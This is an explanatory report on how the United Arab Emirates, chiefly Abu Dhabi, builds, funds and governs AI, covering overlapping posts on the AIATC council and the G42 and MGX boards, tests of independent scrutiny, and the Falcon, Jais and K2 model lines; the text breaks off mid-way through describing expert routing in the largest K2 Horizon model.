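# The United Arab Emirates as AI developer, investor and regulator

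## Which Emirati bodies build, fund and regulate AI?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. Its state bodies train large language models, run data centres, buy stakes in foreign AI companies and write the country's AI policy. Most of these bodies belong to Abu Dhabi, one of the seven monarchies, where a small circle of officials and members of the ruling Al Nahyan family directs them. Who could inspect, criticise or stop them depends on which powers the federation holds and which it leaves to its members. The country's main AI laboratories and funds are outside the federal government, where its AI minister sits.

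### The federation and its members

The federation dates from December 1971, according to the UAE Government's *Political system and government*. Each of its seven members (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al-Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al-Khaimah) has its own ruler and government. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, which meets in private. Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to Article 49 in the official English text of the constitution, UAE Legislation's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*. Abu Dhabi and Dubai can therefore each veto such decisions.

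The rulers elect a President from among themselves for a five-year term, and the President appoints a Prime Minister with their approval. By custom, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is always President and the ruler of Dubai is always Prime Minister, according to Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries*. The current President is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Ruler of Abu Dhabi, whose fellow rulers elected him on 14 May 2022, according to UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council*. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Ruler of Dubai, is Prime Minister and Vice President.

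The Prime Minister chairs the federal Cabinet, which drafts laws and runs the federal ministries. Ministers answer to the President and the Supreme Council, who can remove them, and parliament has no power to vote them out. For example, in May 2026 the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, chaired a Cabinet meeting in Abu Dhabi on a strategy the President had ordered to put agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with little human direction) into half of the federal government's services and operations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* also records a plan to train 80,000 government employees in such tools.

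Article 62 of the constitution bars the Prime Minister, the deputy prime ministers and federal ministers from commercial activity while in office, from doing business with the federal government or any emirate's government, and from holding more than one official post in an emirate's government alongside their federal post. It does not cover officials who hold posts only in Abu Dhabi's government.

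The Federal National Council is the nearest thing to a parliament. The Executive Affairs Authority, a government agency, accurately describes it as a "consultative parliamentary body" in *Government in the United Arab Emirates*. The council has 40 seats, including eight for Abu Dhabi and eight for Dubai. Since 2006 an electoral college has chosen half of the members, and the rulers have nominated the other half. The council debates draft federal laws and may amend or reject them, but the President can still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. Members can question ministers and discuss any matter of general concern, unless the Cabinet tells them that the discussion would harm the country's high interests. The Cabinet can reject their recommendations but must give reasons.

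### Why the money and the models are in Abu Dhabi

Article 23 of the constitution makes natural resources the public property of the emirate in which they lie. Abu Dhabi has the great bulk of the country's oil and oil money, but passes only a share of its income to the federal budget. That is the main reason Abu Dhabi controls the expensive parts of AI (chips, data centres, research staff, stakes in foreign companies). It also largely explains why Fanack's *Politics of UAE* describes the country as a loose federation that Abu Dhabi dominates. Abu Dhabi's government presents AI as preparation for the time after oil, and spoke of a "post-hydrocarbon economy" when it announced its AI council.

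The 1971 constitution also leaves Abu Dhabi free to act alone. Articles 120 and 121 list the subjects reserved to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, telecommunications, education, company law and intellectual property. Everything else belongs to the emirates. Neither article lists scientific research, public investment or AI, so Abu Dhabi could found a research council, a university and an AI policy council under laws signed by its own ruler.

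Federal law prevails where it conflicts with an emirate's law, and several subjects reserved to the federation closely affect AI. These include company law, intellectual property, and how far the financial free zones, which have their own commercial rules, may depart from federal law. But a federal AI minister's daily work concerns federal ministries and the services they provide to the public, and the post does not come with control of a laboratory or a sovereign fund.

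### The bodies one by one

The organisations below include government councils and companies. All are state-linked, which here means that the government, a sovereign fund, or a member of the ruling family acting in office owns, funds or chairs them, even if they are registered as private companies.

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) is Abu Dhabi's government research body. Its founding law of 20 May 2020, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), attaches it to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, whose chairman appoints ATRC's board. The law makes ATRC a policy body, a funder and a developer, responsible for proposing research policy, drafting the standards for research contracts, approving grants, running research programmes and setting up companies.

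ATRC develops AI through the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which also dates from 2020 and makes the Falcon family of language models. The 2020 law does not name TII, so the institute is part of the state through its position under ATRC, not through a statute of its own.

The then Ruler of Abu Dhabi signed the law founding Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) on 8 September 2019, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019). The university is attached to the Executive Council in the same way as ATRC, and the council's chairman appoints its trustees. Its first listed source of income is an annual grant from the Abu Dhabi government. It may also start companies and advise "any entity", local or international. The law does not provide separately for the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which makes the K2 models. Together,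 the university and institute develop AI and, to a lesser extent, give advice.

G42 is a company founded in 2018 that develops AI models, sells AI and cloud services, builds data centres and makes investments. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the President.

Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund that invests public money on behalf of Abu Dhabi's government. It began in 2002 and holds assets in many industries.

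MGX is a specialist technology investment company whose founding partners are Mubadala and G42. Abu Dhabi's AI policy council announced its launch on 11 March 2024, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This is unusual, since in many countries the office that writes technology policy does not launch investment companies.

UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed established the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), a policy council for the emirate of Abu Dhabi, by law on 22 January 2024. The official announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*, shows that he was acting as the emirate's ruler, and it limits the council's task to policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment in Abu Dhabi. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced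 Technology Council* wrongly files the council under national and central government. More importantly, it reports that the council also picks investment priorities and starts investment and research projects itself. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council, and the chief executives of Mubadala and G42 are members.

It is less clear whether AIATC is also a regulator. Its founding announcement has it "developing and implementing policies and strategies" and mentions no licences, inspections or fines. In February 2025 the President reconstituted the council and enlarged it from six members to nine. The state news agency's report, carried by Sharjah24 (2025), said the council had been "regulating" since its creation, but one word in a news report is weak evidence that it has the power to regulate. Going by the announcements, AIATC is a policy body with some role in investment.

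The last body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, is federal and reports directly to the Cabinet. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid approved it on 14 June 2026. Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, uses another English name, the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It takes over the work of three older offices, one for AI and the digital economy, one for digital government and one for data. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it will propose legislation and set standards, must secure compliance "across federal entities", and will run its own AI data platforms. It is mainly a policy body, but it will also operate some of the kind of technology it sets standards for.

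| Body | Government behind it | Start | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | 2002 | Investor |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | 2018 | Developer and investor |
| MBZUAI, with IFM | Abu Dhabi | 2019 | Developer |
| ATRC | Abu Dhabi | 2020 | Policy body, funder and developer |
| TII | Abu Dhabi, under ATRC | 2020 | Developer |
| AIATC | Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Policy body with a role in investment |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Investor |
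| AI and Data Authority | Federal | 2026 | Policy body with a role in operations |

### From the first AI minister to the 2026 reorganisation

In 2017 Omar Al Olama joined the federal Cabinet as the world's first minister for AI, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026), and nine years later he became chairman of the new Authority. Abu Dhabi created nearly all the important bodies in between, and sometimes changed its plans. For example, the law that founded ATRC in May 2020 also repealed a 2019 law that had set up an Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority.

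- 2017: Omar Al Olama becomes federal minister of state for AI.
- 2018: G42 begins work in Abu Dhabi.
- September 2019: Abu Dhabi founds MBZUAI.
- May 2020: Abu Dhabi founds ATRC, and TII follows under it.
- May 2022: Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed becomes President of the federation.
- January 2024: acting as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the President creates AIATC.
- March 2024: AIATC announces MGX.
- February 2025: the President reconstitutes AIATC with nine members.
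- May 2026: the federal Cabinet takes up the plan for agentic AI in half of government services.
- June 2026: the Prime Minister merges three federal offices into the AI and Data Authority.

The 2026 reorganisation merged three federal offices into the Authority. The announcement describes the Authority as the "single national body" for data, AI and digital government. It also gives the Authority the task of aligning federal and local digital projects, but the Authority did not absorb AIATC.

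### What counts as independent scrutiny

Every organisation of this size has someone who checks its books or products, so the question is whether that scrutiny is independent. Scrutiny is independent if the people running the organisation do not appoint, pay or dismiss the examiner, and the examiner has access to the facts and can publish them or act on them. This definition gives four tests.

1. Separate appointment. Somebody other than the leaders of the examined body chooses the examiner, pays the examiner and decides whether the examiner stays.
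2. Access. The examiner sees the things that matter (the model, the test results, the contracts, the accounts) and does not depend on what the body chooses to announce.
3. Freedom to publish. The examiner can release an unwelcome finding without asking permission and without fear of punishment.
4. Power to stop or penalise. The examiner can block a model release, a purchase or a shipment, or can impose a cost that the body would rather avoid.

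To count fully as independent scrutiny, an examiner must pass the first two tests and at least one of the others. An auditor who can publish findings but not impose penalties qualifies. So does a regulator who can impose penalties but keeps the findings confidential, although outsiders then have to trust that the regulator was diligent.

The first test needs care in Abu Dhabi because a few people hold many posts there. An examiner may be independent of a company's managers but owe the job to the same person who appointed them. For this test, someone who appoints a body's board, approves its budget and can rewrite its functions counts as one of the people running it.

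ATRC's overseers pass some of the tests and fail others. Its law requires outside auditors, but ATRC's board appoints them and sets their fee, so they fail the appointment test however well they know the accounts. The Executive Council stands above the board. It receives a report on ATRC's work and finances every three months and can take functions away from it, so it has good access and real power. But the Council's chairman appoints the board, and the law does not require anyone to publish the reports. Neither the auditors nor the Executive Council therefore counts as independent, although between them they see a great deal of ATRC's work and finances.

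A researcher at a foreign university who downloads and tests a Falcon model is in nearly the opposite position. Nobody in Abu Dhabi hired the researcher or can stop them from publishing the results. But the researcher sees only what TII has released, cannot learn about TII's internal tests from the download, and cannot make TII withdraw or change the model.

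## Do the same people make the rules and run the companies?

Largely the same people do both. Four people sit on AIATC, Abu Dhabi's AI policy council, and on the boards of G42 and MGX. They are Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs all three; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, who heads the emirate's finance department; and Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42. All four have been on the council since it began with six members in January 2024. The council therefore makes policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment for companies that its own leading members direct. How much this overlap matters depends partly on whether the council regulates anything.

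### What the council does

An Abu Dhabi law created the council, so neither the federal Cabinet nor the Federal National Council had to approve it. The powers listed in Digital Policy Alert's summary of the law are mostly those of a development agency. The council picks investment priorities, starts its own projects, draws up financing plans with domestic and foreign partners, and develops the digital infrastructure that the projects need. None of this is regulation in the usual sense of setting binding rules for companies and punishing those that break them.

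Officials nevertheless describe the council as regulating. The state news agency probably took its February 2025 wording from the official announcement, in which Abu Dhabi Media Office wrote that the council had been "regulating, implementing, and developing policies and strategies" on AI. When the Ruler enlarged the council again in October 2025, the office credited it with "the regulation, implementation, and development of policies and strategies". In the same announcement, the office described the council as leading "funding, investment, and research programmes".

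The law firm White & Case's 2024 guide, *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker UAE*, similarly gave the council's purpose as regulating AI projects, investments and research in the emirate. In October 2026 the state news agency called it Abu Dhabi's highest authority for such projects, investments and research. The agency's Arabic report, published in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026), also says the council sets the frameworks and priorities that govern investment, research and development.

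The case for calling AIATC a regulator therefore rests on more than one word in a news report. But all these descriptions concern policies, investment or research, and none mentions model safety or a power to punish companies. Most plausibly, the council decides what Abu Dhabi will fund and build, and on what terms. That would be industrial policy in most countries, but it comes close to regulation in Abu Dhabi because the main developers there depend on state money, and whoever directs that money can halt a project without a power to license it.

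Sheikh Tahnoon treats policy and investment as one job. According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed*, he told a council meeting that the council's core objective was to develop and implement AI policies and strategies, and that this included drawing up funding, investment and research programmes. The government press office's page of news about the council, *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, includes MGX board meetings, two research centres that G42 and Microsoft planned together, and the release of TII's Falcon 2 model. This grouping is weak evidence about legal powers, but it suggests that officials make little distinction between the council and the companies.

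### The eleven members

The Ruler has appointed every member of the council in three rounds, starting with six people in January 2024. He added three more on 12 February 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* (2025) identifies them as two federal ministers and an official who heads two offices close to the Ruler. Two more members joined in October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). The October announcement also lists Al Mubarak, an ordinary member in the two earlier announcements, as secretary general. No member has left. Al Bayan reported that all eleven attended the meeting of 6 October 2026.

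| Member | Joined | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan (chair) | January 2024 | Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi; National Security Adviser; chair of G42; chair of MGX |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan (vice-chair) | January 2024 | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi; chair of the Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak (secretary general) | January 2024 | Managing director and group chief executive of Mubadala; vice-chair of MGX; chair of MBZUAI's trustees; director of G42 |
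| Jassem Al Zaabi | January 2024 | Chair of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance; chair of the telecoms group e&; director of G42 and MGX; trustee of MBZUAI |
| Faisal Al Bannai | January 2024 | Secretary general of ATRC; adviser to the President on strategic research and advanced technology; chair of the state defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | Group chief executive and director of G42; director of MGX; chair of the hospital Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi |
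| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | Chair of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs; chair of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology |
| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Investment; managing director and chief executive of the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund ADQ |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the state auditor |
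| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Chair of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement; board member of ATRC |

Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) lists most of these posts as of October 2025, and some members may have changed jobs since. Later reports confirm the most important ones. Sheikh Tahnoon was still Deputy Ruler and National Security Adviser in October 2026, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Saudi Arabia's Minister of Defence in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Al Bannai still ran ATRC that month, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). The hospital post is in Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's biography *Peng Xiao*, which lists his council seat and his G42 job side by side under his name.

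At least five of the council's eleven members lead a body that its policies affect, and a wider count gives at least eight. The five chair or run an organisation that develops AI or invests Abu Dhabi's money: Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Bannai, Al Suwaidi and Peng Xiao. The wider count adds Al Zaabi, Sheikh Khaled and Al Kuttab. Al Zaabi heads the finance department and a telecoms group, and sits on the boards of G42 and MGX. Sheikh Khaled chairs the Executive Council, which ranks above ATRC and MBZUAI. Al Kuttab chairs the government enablement department, and the council has taken up the plan to make Abu Dhabi's government run on AI by 2027. Both counts are minimums because the table leaves out many of the members' lesser posts.

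The wider count leaves out only Al Mazrouei, Al Jaber and Abushibs, who is the state's auditor. None of the eleven comes from a foreign institution, a campaign group or a private company without state backing, and none is there as an academic.

Family ties add to the overlap. The Ruler's brother chairs the council, and the Ruler's son, Sheikh Khaled, is vice-chair. Sheikh Khaled also now chairs the Executive Council, a post that gives him power over a fellow member, Al Bannai, who is ATRC's secretary general. In 2020 the Executive Council's chairman appointed ATRC's secretary general and board by a resolution printed in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette.

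Al Bannai's roles show how closely research, sales and policy can be linked. On 12 October 2026 he attended an ATRC meeting at which the company Tactica AI presented software to Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the federal defence minister and a possible government customer. The software merges data from many sources and recommends decisions to commanders and crisis managers. Tactica built it on technology from TII, and one of the company's co-founders is TII's chief innovation officer, Al Bayan reported. Omar Al Olama, the federal AI minister, also attended. Al Bannai runs the government body that does the research behind the product, and he sits on the council that sets policy for the whole field.

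The same pattern appears among people who are not on the council. Mansoor Al Mansoori was G42's chief operating officer from 2020 to 2023. G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI* describes him as vice-chairman of Presight AI, a data analytics company in the G42 group, and chairman of the satellite company Space42. It also lists him as a member of ATRC's board and of the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, which receives ATRC's quarterly reports.

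### The boards of G42 and MGX

Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting of G42's board at the end of 2025. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* names six other directors: Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao, Brad Smith, Egon Durban and Martin Edelman. Four of the seven are on AIATC, the council above the board, and Tahnoon leads both bodies. At the meeting, the board reaffirmed its confidence in G42's management and governance, as one would expect given Tahnoon's two roles.

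The other three directors are American. Smith is the president of Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42. He joined the board as part of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Durban is co-chief executive of Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, and his seat also came with an investment by his firm, as Silver Lake announced at the time. Edelman was G42's group counsel in late 2024, according to Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft’s Smith at the table* (2024). The American investor Ray Dalio attended the 2024 board meeting covered in that article but is not among the directors named a year later.

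Circuit also noted that Sheikh Tahnoon chaired both International Holding Company, a large conglomerate, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign funds. His interest in the local AI industry therefore extends beyond his two AI companies.

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, Al Mubarak is vice-chairman, and Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao are directors. At least four of the council's six original members later joined the board of a company the council had launched, and two of them, Al Mubarak and Peng Xiao, run MGX's founding partners.

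Money and decisions can pass through all these bodies without anyone outside the group having to agree. The council sets priorities for AI investment. Mubadala can supply capital, MGX can invest it, and G42 can build or operate what the capital pays for. Al Mubarak has a senior post at the council, Mubadala and MGX, and a vote at G42. This is not evidence that anyone has misused a post.

The campus of AI data centres that the UAE and the United States are developing in Abu Dhabi is the clearest case so far of the same people making the rules and running the companies. G42 is building the campus and several American companies will help to operate it, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. The announcement includes a statement by Sheikh Tahnoon and identifies him as Deputy Ruler and chairman of AIATC, although he also chairs G42. In October 2026 the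 council he chairs reviewed progress on the campus his own company is building.

### A safety rule for G42, step by step

Suppose someone in Abu Dhabi wants a rule that would stop G42 from releasing a large model until it has tested whether the model could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, and an official has accepted the results. No such rule is on record, but we can trace who would handle one from the posts in the table.

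1. Proposal. AIATC develops AI policy for the emirate, so the idea would most naturally start there. Sheikh Tahnoon would chair the discussion, Al Mubarak would be the secretary general, and Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao would take part. All four are G42 directors.
2. Permission to draft. Since 2024 every Abu Dhabi government authority has needed permission from the Abu Dhabi Executive Office before it starts to draft a local law, according to the law firm Galadari in Galadari's *Enhancing Local Legislative Governance*. Al Mazrouei, the office's chairman in October 2025, is a member of AIATC.
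3. Approval. If the rule were a law, the Ruler would sign it. If it were something less formal, the Executive Council could probably approve it, as it approves other programmes. In September 2026, for example, it agreed to expand the emirate's "liveability" strategy and a nurseries project, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Sheikh Khaled, AIATC's vice-chair, presides there.
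4. Compliance. Peng Xiao, as chief executive, would have to run the tests and hold back the model until the results were in. He would answer to a board under Sheikh Tahnoon.
5. Enforcement. It is not clear who would do this. In 2024 lawyers at White & Case found no legally binding duties specific to AI developers outside the country's financial free zones, and no enforcement action against any AI operator. The rule would have to give the job to somebody, either AIATC itself or a department under the Executive Council.

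The overlap would do the most harm in enforcement. An official who wanted to block a release would be overruling a company whose chairman is Deputy Ruler, National Security Adviser and head of the AI policy council. Only the Ruler, his brother, clearly outranks him in Abu Dhabi.

A federal rule would go through different bodies, but some of the same people would be involved. The new AI and Data Authority may propose legislation. Aletihad (2026) reported in September that the federal Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development had met to review the government's agentic AI project. Its chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, is another of the President's brothers. The Supreme Council, where Abu Dhabi has a veto, would then need to ratify any federal law.

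Sheikh Tahnoon could still introduce a safety rule if he wanted one. He could put it on the agenda, win his colleagues' support and have G42 comply, perhaps faster than any Western government could. But even as an official government rule, it would be self-regulation, because it would depend on his continued agreement as G42's chairman.

### How the council compares with an independent regulator

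The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, publishes advice on how to protect regulators from undue influence, including how a regulator's leaders get and keep their posts, where its budget comes from, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it publishes its decisions. The OECD also advises governments to separate the job of owning state companies from the job of regulating their markets. The UAE is not a member and has no duty to follow this advice. AIATC may also be less of a regulator than some descriptions of it imply, but if it is Abu Dhabi's highest authority on AI, it is reasonable to judge it by these standards.

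The Ruler picks the council's members, much as governments choose regulators in most countries. The council is weak on the protections that usually follow appointment: a fixed term, limited grounds for dismissal, and a ban on holding a post or a financial interest in a regulated company. The three announcements of appointments mention no term and no grounds for dismissal. There is clearly no ban on posts in regulated companies, since the chief executive of G42 has been a member from the start. The Ruler changed the membership twice in 2025 by simple resolution. So far he has only added people, but nothing in the announcements would stop him from removing an inconvenient member.

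The announcements do not mention a budget either, whereas MBZUAI's founding law lists its sources of income. If AIATC draws on the emirate's general budget, the finance department would presumably help decide how much it gets. Al Zaabi, who chairs that department, is a director of both G42 and MGX.

Conflict-of-interest rules matter especially here, and again the announcements contain none. The simplest would be recusal, meaning that members leave the room when the council discusses a company they direct. This would be workable, since seven members would remain if the four G42 directors stepped out, and Sheikh Khaled could preside. Al Bannai and Al Kuttab might have to leave as well, because both have posts at ATRC, whose institute makes models that compete with G42's. That would leave five members. They would not be independent, because they would owe their seats to the Ruler and be judging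 the Deputy Ruler's company, but recusal would at least keep G42's directors out of decisions about G42.

Article 62 of the federal constitution restricts the business activities and outside posts of federal ministers. Two of the eleven, Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi, are federal ministers, and in October 2025 Al Suwaidi was also running ADQ. It is unclear whether managing a sovereign fund counts as commercial activity that the article forbids, or whether a seat on AIATC counts as an official post in an emirate's government. The article does not apply to Sheikh Tahnoon, because it does not cover the office of National Security Adviser.

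Short press reports cover the council's meetings. The one from 6 October 2026 gives the date, the attendees and the subjects discussed: the American-Emirati campus, research, the recruitment of specialists, open-source models and the government's own use of AI. It includes a statement by Sheikh Tahnoon that Abu Dhabi wants to help develop AI and not just adopt it, but no decisions, votes, reasons or declarations of interest. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025) covered similar subjects a year earlier: a digital strategy for government, world developments in AI, and updates on projects and investments. Such reports show what interests the council, but not what it has decided about any company or why.

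AIATC therefore falls short of the standard on appointments and on publishing its decisions, and nothing in its announcements shows that it meets the standard on budget or conflicts of interest. It also combines ownership and regulation in the way the OECD advises against. None of this would be very troubling if the council only gave advice, but Abu Dhabi's officials describe it as much more than an adviser.

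### The case for joining the roles

One strong argument for the arrangement is speed. The council announced MGX seven weeks after its own creation. When the United States published an AI plan in July 2025, the UAE's ambassador in Washington responded the same day. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (Al Otaiba, 2025) described the UAE as ready to "fast track" its AI partnership with the United States. A government can make such offers with confidence when the same people control the policy, the capital and the construction company, which is a large advantage for a small country competing for chips and foreign partners.

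Speed is a good reason to let one group decide what to build, but not to let it also decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release, because a safety check is meant to let somebody slow things down. Al Otaiba's statement also promised a "Gold Standard" for securing models, chips, data and access. That standard concerns theft and unauthorised use, which American officials worry about, and would not by itself show whether a G42 model is dangerous in the hands of legitimate users.

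A related argument is that this overlap helps coordination. A large AI project needs electricity, land, imported chips, foreign agreements and billions of dollars, and in Abu Dhabi a different body handles each of these. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) suggested that the council would bring technology strategy closer to the Ruler and the Executive Council. Because its members include the heads of the finance department, the main investment funds, the research council and G42, it can quickly settle matters that might otherwise take months. But these people can meet, share information and agree on plans without G42's directors having a vote on G42's obligations. Abu Dhabi could keep the council as it is for investment and infrastructure, and give safety rules to a separate body with different members.

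Critics of such arrangements usually underrate the argument from expertise. The UAE has a small population and a young AI industry, and few people there have run a laboratory or negotiated for a large shipment of chips. A council without Peng Xiao or Al Bannai would know much less about AI. Regulators in bigger countries have a similar problem and often hire from the companies they oversee, but usually the new employee leaves the company first, or the company's experts give evidence and others decide. Abu Dhabi could do the same, for instance by using MBZUAI's researchers as technical advisers. But Al Mubarak chairs the university's trustees, which would limit the researchers' independence too.

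Supporters can also point to accountability. In many countries, responsibility for AI is spread over so many ministries, agencies and private boards that nobody is clearly to blame when something goes wrong. But if a G42 model caused a disaster, Sheikh Tahnoon would clearly be responsible, because he chairs both the company and the council, and the Ruler could remove him from the council by resolution. He and his colleagues also have strong reasons to avoid such a disaster, since it would damage Abu Dhabi's reputation and its access to American technology.

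This partly addresses the conflict of interest. State owners who expect to stay in power for decades may well care more about long-term harm than managers focused on the next quarter's results. But they have more reason to prevent harms that would hurt Abu Dhabi itself than harms that would fall on people elsewhere or be hard to trace, and the same incentives may encourage officials to keep an embarrassing test result quiet. Accountability is also to one man, and the public cannot vote the council out. Outsiders have only short press reports to go on, so they would struggle to find out that anything had gone wrong.

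The foreign directors are the remaining possible source of independent scrutiny. Smith is the most important of them, because Microsoft has lawyers, engineers and a reputation to protect, and because G42 values it as a partner. He does reasonably well on the test of appointment, since Microsoft pays him and G42's managers cannot end his career. As a director he should see the company's plans and accounts, which outside researchers cannot. He can object in board meetings, and he can resign, which would publicly embarrass G42.

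But Smith is one of at least seven directors, and four of the others sit on AIATC. Company directors normally keep board discussions confidential, so he would probably not publish a bad finding. Microsoft also profits when G42 does well, which gives him a reason to fix problems quietly and not to delay a valuable product. Durban has a similar incentive because he has Silver Lake's investment to protect. Edelman is an even weaker check, since he was G42's own lawyer in 2024. These three American directors may improve the way G42 is run, and they make it harder for the company to deceive its American partners. But they have no seat on AIATC, so if the council debated a safety rule for G42, the only G42 directors present would be the four Emirati appointees.

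## What AI models have state-linked bodies built, and how close are they to the frontier?

Abu Dhabi's state-linked bodies build capable AI models, but none is currently a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best is the largest K2 Horizon model, which MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released in September 2026. It is well above average for a large downloadable model, but clearly below the best Chinese ones and further below the leading closed models from American companies. Its openness is more unusual than its capability, since IFM has published far more about it than most developers of stronger models have about theirs.

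TII develops Falcon largely independently of G42 and MBZUAI, which together made the Arabic model Jais and then K2 Think. IFM now leads the K2 line.

### Falcon

TII came closest to the frontier in 2023. In May it released Falcon 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Falcon 40B topped the leaderboard for open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Falcon 180B followed in September and ranked first among models without further tuning. It was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, but clearly worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. TII trained both models on NVIDIA chips in Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 for the larger one.

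TII published the weights of both models, which are the files of parameter values needed to run them. It also published about 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its training text, at most about a sixth of the 3.5 trillion tokens used to train Falcon 180B. It released the smaller model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. For Falcon 180B, which was close to the frontier, TII wrote a slightly less permissive licence that restricted companies from selling access to the model.

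TII's later models have been much smaller. Falcon 2, released in 2024, had 11 billion parameters. The Falcon-H1 family of 2025 ranges from 0.5 to 34 billion and combines the usual transformer design with a second type of component that handles long texts with less computation. In October 2026 TII released Falcon-Emirati, with 7 billion parameters. Judging by its releases, TII no longer aims at the frontier, though models of this size are useful on cheap hardware and are a reasonable specialty for a small national institute.

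### From Jais to K2 Horizon

The other line of work also began with a local aim. In August 2023, Inception (a G42 subsidiary), MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras released Jais, a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in California that Cerebras had built with G42. Jais was good at Arabic for its size, but it was clearly not a rival to GPT-4.

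In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Its developers presented it as a match for much larger systems, but outside researchers soon disputed its scores. The developers had built it by further training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than from scratch.

IFM then built its own base model. *K2-V2* (2025), its December 2025 technical report, describes a model "built from scratch" that outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B. This was progress, but Qwen2.5-72B was more than a year old by then. In January 2026 IFM released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. It is built on K2-V2, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026), so it no longer depends on Alibaba's weights.

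K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, with six models of 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) intends the smallest for watches and glasses and the largest for companies with their own servers, and calls the set the largest fully open release in the history of AI. IFM trained all six from scratch but used design elements from Chinese laboratories. According to the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), three of the models copy the depth and width of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the two sparse ones follow a DeepSeek design. Most developers reuse published designs, and doing so does not make them dependent on the company that published the design.

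### How the largest model uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. A sparse model stores many more parameters than it uses at any one time. The largest K2 Horizon model has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 192 small sub-networks, which engineers call experts. When a token reaches such a layer, this happens:

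1. A small component, the router, scores the experts for that token.
2. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and also to one expert that handles every token.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of the eight, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and combines the total with the output of the shared expert.
4. The result moves on to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

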